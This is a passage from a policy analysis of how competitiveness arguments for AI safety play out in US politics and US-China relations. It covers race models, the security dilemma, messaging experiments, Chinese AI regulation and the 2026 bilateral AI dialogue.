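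He was less accommodating about the waiting period. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic stands to gain from parts of the plan, but so might the public, and the charge doesn't address whether the danger is real. Sacks is a technology investor, so his motives deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

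By then the AI companies had become poor advocates for these arguments. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. A Republican official persuaded by the case for weight security would therefore have had good reason not to credit Anthropic for it.

### Think tanks and former officials

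Security think tanks might be more persuasive messengers, but RAND and CNAS produced several of the arguments themselves, so they are not simply an audience that advocates have won over. CNAS researchers also annotated Biden's memorandum passage by passage in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) the day after he issued it. The think tanks' support shows that the arguments are respectable among security specialists, but not that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

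Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is a stronger example because he specializes in China and technology. Forlini reports that he called the White House's decision to keep the August framework secret "baffling" and said that secret, voluntary rules were not good enough for so important a technology. McGuire, at least, is both concerned about China and in favor of firmer rules at home.

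Other specialists see the same facts as a reason to hurry. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, warned in Foreign Affairs that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos" than many American policymakers hoped. If he is right, holding back an American model protects the country only briefly, and fixing vulnerable software matters more. The June 2 order follows this logic by setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes.

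Mark Beall, a former official, now works for an advocacy group, so his statements are better evidence of how to address security officials than of what they think. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's AI center. In February 2026 he called Anthropic's limits on military use reasonable and said that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. His view carries weight because he was running Maven when Google's employees rebelled against it, and he might have been expected to side with the Pentagon. But two former officials cannot represent the whole profession, and neither now decides what the Pentagon buys.

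Some of this work also depends on donors who cared about AI safety before it became a security issue. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and it has funded AI research at CNAS. Its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. CNAS also takes money from defense contractors and technology companies, many of which would like the government to buy AI faster. This funding doesn't make RAND's security levels wrong, since other experts can check them. But think tanks that share a donor should not count as independent converts when they reach similar conclusions.

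### Policy or vocabulary

In 2025 the government changed how it talked about AI safety more than it changed its testing. CAISI lost the word "Safety" from its name but kept evaluating models, and the Action Plan called for research that would have been familiar to Biden's officials. Competitiveness arguments may have helped this work survive by giving officials a justification that did not sound like regulation. The work probably survived for other reasons too, since any government would want to know whether a model can help attack its power grid.

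In 2026 the policy changed, most clearly on hacking and theft. The NSA now judges which models are dangerous enough to review, and agencies have orders to help companies protect their secrets. These steps closely match the argument that better security helps the United States compete, although Mythos and Chinese distillation explain their timing better than any think-tank paper.

Very little became compulsory for AI companies. The review, the help with security and the accord were all voluntary for a developer that sold nothing to the government. The administration accepted safety measures that took American companies almost no time and resisted those that might delay them. Trump would not sign an order that allowed for 90 days of voluntary review, so he was unlikely to accept a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days.

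## How talk of winning could speed up the race

The Trump administration accepted some safety measures once they seemed to help the United States win the race with China. Several scholars think it is dangerous to win support for safety this way. An advocate who tells a senator that testing will help beat China also implies that the United States must beat China. If the senator remembers only the second message, the senator may next vote to speed up AI development. Chinese officials can also hear that message and may decide that they have to hurry.

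### The security dilemma

The worry is older than AI. The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed it in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, a country that builds missiles out of fear gives its neighbor a reason to be afraid. When the neighbor builds missiles too, the first country's fears seem justified. This can happen even if neither country wants a war.

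Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending, which would make waiting more dangerous. The second is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade a neighbor, so building one doesn't alarm the neighbor. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and states can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

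AI could come close to that worst case. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI systems the way spies count planes or missiles, and that tests of their abilities are imprecise. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make a first strike tempting. James Fearon, another political scientist, expects countermeasures to prevent this. But a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

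Anthropic's model Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell defense from offense. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations to secure their software, and the Firefox team used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who saw the model as a weapon. The analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

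### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the danger with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

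Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The two choices are equally good when

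*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ / *e*.

This is the most safety the leader can choose, up to a maximum of 1, without making gambling the better option for the follower. The leader can therefore choose more safety when its lead is longer, and less when enmity is greater. If capability varies over the same range as safety, the average chance of a disaster in the model is 67 percent when enmity is 1 and 42 percent when it is 0.5.

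The competitiveness argument for safety has two opposite effects on how much safety the model allows. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, while the argument is that the reduction is smaller. If each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units, the same reasoning gives *s* = Δ / (*ke*), so a lower *k* allows more safety. But if the argument also convinces people that losing would be terrible, it raises *e*, which allows less safety. The table uses invented numbers and a lead of 0.3.

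| What the argument changes | Price of safety | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40 percent |
| Safety seems cheaper | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25 percent |
| Safety seems cheaper, losing a little worse | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 38 percent |
| Safety seems cheaper, losing much worse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 53 percent |

In this example, a 25% rise in enmity cancels the benefit of making safety 20% cheaper. Nobody has measured either effect, so the model can't show which is larger in practice.

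The follower decides whether to gamble on safety to catch up, so its enmity toward the leader limits how careful the leader can be if it wants to stay ahead. China is the follower in AI models, so an American speech could do harm if it convinced Chinese officials that an American victory would be a catastrophe for them, even if the speech changed no votes in Congress.

A good reply to this is that the model assumes the leader already takes as much care as the race allows. If the United States is taking less because its politicians exaggerate the cost of testing, persuading them that testing is cheap makes AI safer even if China changes nothing. The weak form of the competitiveness argument makes this case without requiring anyone to fear China more.

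Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes another later model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. That result poses a problem for people who recommend military testing on the grounds that it speeds up adoption.

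*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence about how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but each use added to the player's risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers concluded that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behavior, early habits and attitudes to risk all contributed to unsafe choices. The experiment did not test whether the way people talk about a race affects their choices.

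### The case against race talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both race rhetoric and a real race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) made a stronger claim, that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He disputed that China is already competing for a permanent lead, but he did not dismiss the possibility of one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI might plausibly reach a point where the leader can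 keep its advantage indefinitely.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives examples of American companies using the story. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

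People worried about AI safety have told the story too. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a group of allied democracies build AI quickly, deny their rivals the best chips, and offer those rivals a share of the benefits if they cooperated. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. He then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. The article also names Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, among the people and groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy of containing China, so it is not simply an attack on the safety movement's opponents.

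These examples show that the story has been profitable, but it could still be true. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is more convincing about the Chinese government, whose main AI plan does not mention AGI, than about Chinese companies, which compete hard whatever their government's aims.

The critics also fear that describing AI development as a race could make it one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays that takes this view. The most direct evidence is an anecdote in the Transformer article about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which states that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, had made things very hard for people in China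 who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the harm the critics predict.

### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two assumptions that a supporter of racing is likely to make: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. If both are true, China could not safely let the United States finish first, and would have a reason to sabotage or attack American AI projects before they succeeded. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would make people more likely to lose control of AI and would endanger liberal democracy.

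Safety advocates who tell hawks that the winner in AI will rule the world may persuade them to protect the technology, but the claim also gives Beijing its strongest reason to interfere.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for the United States: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are cautious about the risk of war, because they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over its rival's software and think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, or if there were already a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

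Rendall and colleagues also criticize the idea behind Amodei's pacing plan. Aschenbrenner had put it in similar terms in 2024, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for safety work. They reply that this assumes China would not strike first and Washington would want to use its lead that way. Trump's response to Amodei in September gives good reason to doubt the second assumption.

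The main point of disagreement is what Beijing would do if Washington held back. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and talk makes little difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest and makes its opponent more likely to race. If they are right, each side might hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. Talk of winning would then do harm by destroying that expectation.

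### The case for a secure lead

Anthropic's *2028* makes the most complete case on the other side, arguing that a close race endangers safety. When Chinese laboratories are just behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure.

Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because Washington would then have more to offer or withhold. It objects to the word "race", which suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI.

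The formula *s* = Δ / *e* partly supports Anthropic, since doubling the lead allows as much extra safety as halving enmity. Closely matched rivals were also especially dangerous in Stafford and colleagues' model. But Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead by cutting off Chinese companies' access to chips and American models. If that doubled both the lead and Beijing's enmity, the two effects would cancel out.

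The paper's wording could add to the enmity. In the future Anthropic hopes for, the United States has an "overwhelming AI advantage", and Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and is worried about the Communist Party, but a Chinese official could still read this vision as a plan to keep China permanently behind.

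The history of nuclear weapons also counts against the idea that a large lead brings cooperation. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to research that Hatz summarizes, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Two cases can't settle the matter for AI, but Anthropic offers no example of a large lead producing an agreement.

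Others say the race exists whatever American advocates say. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and chips, so it benefits from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. NIPP expects Americans to obey any joint rules and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that China doesn't. If that is right, gentler words from Americans would not get China to slow down.

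A related defense is that one more voice hardly matters. As Abiri notes, American politicians already invoke the race routinely to oppose regulation, so a safety advocate who repeats it to a committee full of China hawks tells them nothing new. This is a fair point about a single hearing, but it is weaker for the safety movement as a whole. Politicians expect opponents of regulation to talk about China, and if supporters of regulation agree with them, nobody is left to question the premise.

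The evidence on which country's attitude changed first is limited. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used an AI model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. It found that the two countries came to see each other as rivals one after the other. One side's words may have influenced the other's, or one side may have noticed a real conflict of interests earlier. The study covers the whole relationship, of which AI is a small part.

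People can also want American leadership in AI without calling it an arms race. *Mainframes*, an analysis of AI rhetoric by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that leading in strategic areas of AI is an important goal. But it finds that the arms race story obscures more than it clarifies about which uses of AI deserve priority.

### Experiments with race messages

If race talk makes people more eager to race, experiments should be able to detect it. An early one, by Zhang and Dafoe, appeared in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they told American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

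- The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- The second said an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

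Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with investing more in military AI by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead changed little, which is mildly reassuring for people who use competitiveness arguments. But every respondent, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of hearing about a race. Many respondents also saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated.

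*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* tested messages about China as a threat and found that they shifted Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy preferences in parallel, no matter who delivered the message. The messages did not significantly reduce the two parties' dislike of each other. If the messenger also makes little difference on AI, a warning about China from a safety advocate could be as effective as one from a hawk and have the same side effects.

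A much smaller test suggests the opposite. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half first imagined being president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, which may have raised their estimates. The result is barely evidence, because the sample was small and its members had chosen to join a forum where AI risk is a favorite subject.

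Polls show that many Americans already care about winning. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) used verbal answers instead of a numerical scale, and 43 percent called it extremely or very important. Pew also found that three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. Tests of the models show that the United States is ahead. The mistaken belief could be dangerous if voters who feel they are behind react like the participants in the race experiment.

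Voters may not need a China argument to support safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by a group that campaigns for regulation, reported that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered. Both polls asked people to make a choice that real politics may not require, and neither tested how talk of a race affects their views. But the results suggest that advocates need competitiveness arguments mainly for politicians and could leave them out when addressing the public.

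### How each argument looks from Beijing

Some arguments for safety should alarm a Chinese official much more than others. Under Jervis's second condition, a measure is less threatening if it plainly can't be used to attack or coerce anyone. The ranking below, from least to most threatening, is a judgment based partly on that condition.

| Argument | What a Chinese official might fear |
|---|---|
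| Guard model weights against theft | Losing a way to catch up |
| Prevent an AI disaster at home | Very little, since a disaster could spread to China |
| Sell trusted AI abroad | Losing customers and influence to American suppliers |
| Slow down while using chip controls to keep the lead | Staying behind permanently |
| Make military AI reliable in order to win wars | A faster and more dangerous enemy |

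Guarding model weights is much like building Jervis's fortress, since it protects the United States without threatening anyone else. China would also find it hard to object publicly to losing the chance to steal them. Blocking distillation is more provocative because it takes away something Chinese companies already use.

Work on preventing accidents can help both countries. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason, which is that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a powerful system. Such sharing has limits, because helping a rival with complicated technology can expose secrets and so requires a good deal of trust.

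The pacing plan would send Beijing a mixed message. A voluntary American slowdown should reassure Chinese officials, but the chip controls that let the United States slow down without losing its lead should worry them. They may focus more on the controls, which have already done China some harm, than on a slowdown that has hardly begun.

The military argument's effect on the race depends most on how advocates phrase it. Flournoy's version promises faster American decisions in battle, which would frighten an adversary. Advocates could instead argue that better testing might stop an air defense battery from mistaking a Chinese airliner for a missile. This version may appeal less to senators, but it gives the Pentagon an equally good reason to test, and China would also want the tests to succeed.

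## How China has responded

One worry is that American talk of winning speeds up the race. If that talk had pushed Beijing to hurry, Chinese regulators should have relaxed their safety rules and Chinese developers should have tested less. In 2025 and 2026, regulators mostly tightened their rules and developers mostly tested more. This is only rough evidence against the worry, because nobody knows what China would have done without that talk. The Chinese participant who complained in Shanghai about Trump's AI Action Plan implied that the rules might have been stricter without the plan.

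### Rules and laboratory practice

China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that over four years China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation. Companies must register their models and put them through tests, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards.

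China wrote its early AI rules to control what AI created and spread online. Regulators learn little about whether a model could escape human control by testing it for forbidden political content. They have since used the same regulatory system to introduce labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and the first safeguards for AI agents.

In September 2026 Beijing published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which now explicitly covers the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The framework is a policy document and the law is only a plan, so neither yet shows what regulators would do to a company that ignored the risk.

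The companies had published few safety reports. Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report. Several large Chinese companies then did more within a few weeks. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its newest flagship closed. DeepSeek had already paid for an outside assessment of V4 Pro.

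Chinese researchers have also warned about the risks of AI. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control were already present and could be measured. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, said that AI able to improve itself would require international cooperation to keep the world safe.

### Safety as a field of competition

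Thorbecke concludes that the United States and China now compete on safety too. She writes that if the two countries insist on competing, there are worse contests than one over who can control the technology. She compares uncontrolled AI to a race car without steering or brakes, which is close to the strong form of the competitiveness argument. She also thinks China's efforts weaken the American objection that the United States can't slow down because China won't.

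Her examples come from a few weeks of releases, and some have other explanations. Alibaba, for instance, may have kept its best model closed to make money from it. Companies that compete on safety may also compete on appearances, since customers notice an 81-page report more easily than a model that behaves well under attack. Comparable tests by outsiders would be better evidence than the number of reports.

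A contest over safety would also weaken the trusted-export argument. If Chinese models became as safe as American ones and stayed cheaper, American companies would lose the selling point they hoped safety would give them, so the world would be safer but the United States would be no further ahead.

Thorbecke explains China's motives without relying on American rhetoric. She mentions debates abroad about AI's dangers and growing pressure at home, and argues that a ruling party obsessed with control has little reason to let machines operate unchecked. Officials can believe this even though, as she says, they publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

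### Signs of hardening

China's drive to make its own chips is the clearest sign that the race is getting harder, and American chip controls explain that drive well. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators in July 2026 expected Washington to tighten the controls and agreed that this would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

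A country that can't rely on foreign chips has good reason to make its own, whatever Americans say about safety. But some safety advocates, including Amodei, lobbied for the export controls on chips, so their policies may have intensified the race more than their language did. Even this effect is hard to attribute to them, since many supporters of the controls in Congress care mainly about Chinese military power.

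The second sign is a set of export controls that China proposed on October 16, 2026. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported.

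No public evidence connects this proposal to American safety advocates. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Rivalry is a plausible second motive, because the controls would let Beijing withhold technology from the United States much as Washington withholds chips from China. American laboratories also keep dangerous models' weights at home, which few people in Washington would call aggressive.

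The third sign comes from official replies to American talk of dominance. In October the state broadcaster CCTV quoted Hegseth's promise to win the military AI race with an "AI-first" force, then warned that rushing into military AI carried enormous unknown risks. It cited a CNN story that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the analyst's report and found that AI had helped write it.

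The program presented China as the more responsible power, which is useful propaganda but little evidence of what the Chinese military is building. It targeted an American official, but approvingly quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's point that no country wants AI to take over. In July, state media had also targeted the US government, saying that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

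American actions give Chinese media plenty of other material. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) set calls for cooperation at a Chinese internet conference beside a new American order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so safety advocates' words may have had an effect that isn't documented. But without a documented link, critics of competitiveness arguments are relying mostly on theory, including the security dilemma, and on a few anecdotes about Trump's statements.

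### The official dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

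On September 20, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), they refused to discuss chip controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

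At the summit that followed, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to take the more ambitious step of discussing a slowdown.

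Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported three topics for the November talks in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing a person close to the Chinese negotiators. The first was a shared definition of major risks, including which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. The second was rules for the incident channel, such as deadlines, the information to share and the consequences for failing to report. The third was a larger role for other countries. Bessent's expectations overlapped with these, and he said on November 10 that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

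The public results of the November summit in Shenzhen were much more limited. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the official Chinese account included one line on preventing risks and keeping AI under human control. Thorbecke wrote on December 1 that safety talks "were supposed to take place" beside the summit, but neither leader's remarks made clear whether the promised round of talks had happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

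Abiri pointed out in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump may resist this, since he had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The China objection therefore limited what the United States would discuss, even with China.

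Still, the talks continued despite a good deal of hostility. The leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions.

### What each government means by "safety"

The two governments used different terms even for their September agreement. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". That difference is mostly cosmetic, but the word "safety" causes a more serious problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can refer to whether a machine is reliable or to the security of the state.

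Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words or terms through each text and measured which ones appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. Their measure, normalized pointwise mutual information, is

NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*,*y*),

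where *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of windows containing each word and *p*(*x*,*y*) is the share containing both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. If two words each occur in 10 percent of windows and share 2 percent, twice what chance predicts, the score is about 0.18.

| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety", with scores |
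|---|---|
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation (0.23), auditor (0.23), freedom (0.22) |
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27), information security (0.20), internal market (0.19) |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23), threat (0.21), filing (0.20) |

In these texts, American officials describe safety mainly as an engineering quality, European officials describe it as a property of products on a market, and Chinese officials describe it partly as social stability. An American negotiator who proposes "safety testing" might be thinking of hacking, while a Chinese counterpart thinks first of content that could cause unrest.

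Guo and Zhang go further than their evidence when they conclude that the three governments are regulating fundamentally different things. Word associations depend on which documents the researchers choose, and the American texts included Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The Chinese list also contains "evaluation" and "filing", which an American regulator would recognize. Framework 3.0, which came out after the period they studied, has a section on loss of control, which is at least one danger the two countries have in common. The study doesn't justify giving up on talks, but it is a good reason to start them by defining terms, as the Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to do.

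### Safety in parallel

In July 2026, Sheehan proposed an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", which would not depend on a binding agreement, though one would be welcome. Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI to protect its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would happen inside each country, and the two governments would meet to exchange warnings and testing methods and to learn what the other is doing.

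Americans can learn from technical talks with Chinese officials without trusting them. If the officials say they are testing for a danger, a long technical conversation often reveals whether they have thought seriously about it. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, each side will assume that the other is racing recklessly. He rejects any deal that exchanges American chips for Chinese safety promises, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

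The approach fits the competitiveness argument better than a treaty does, because someone who believes that a safety measure helps the United States win has no reason to wait for China to adopt it too. A treaty makes sense when a country is instead giving something up and needs its rival to do the same.

Sheehan's approach suits only measures that are worth taking alone. By the earlier calculation about disasters at home, a test that takes a few days is worth adopting even if China doesn't adopt one, but a 60-day waiting period isn't. If both countries waited equally long, neither would fall behind, but each would have to rely on the other to wait, and Sheehan's approach does not provide for that. Amodei's call for global coordination and Lifland's hope for a deal with Beijing both concern these harder measures, which depend on both countries. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be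 enough.

### When shared safety helps a rival

Sharing safety methods can also make China stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. Training a model on human ratings can make it safer, but it can also teach the model Communist Party ideology. Developers can use tests of a model's hacking ability to train models to hack better. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

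Even a method that improves only safety can help a rival's armed forces. RAND compares this to giving someone seat belts and brakes, which may encourage them to drive faster. American officials withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The military reliability argument also applies to China. If testing makes American commanders more willing to use AI, it should do the same for Chinese commanders.

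Sheehan would weigh a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either effect that precisely in advance, and a small gain in capability could matter a great deal if it concerned weapons. RAND partly accepts the argument that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but warns that even a few months' advantage could be important if AI progress becomes much faster.

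RAND therefore prefers to begin with less technical subjects, such as risk management, agreed danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it.
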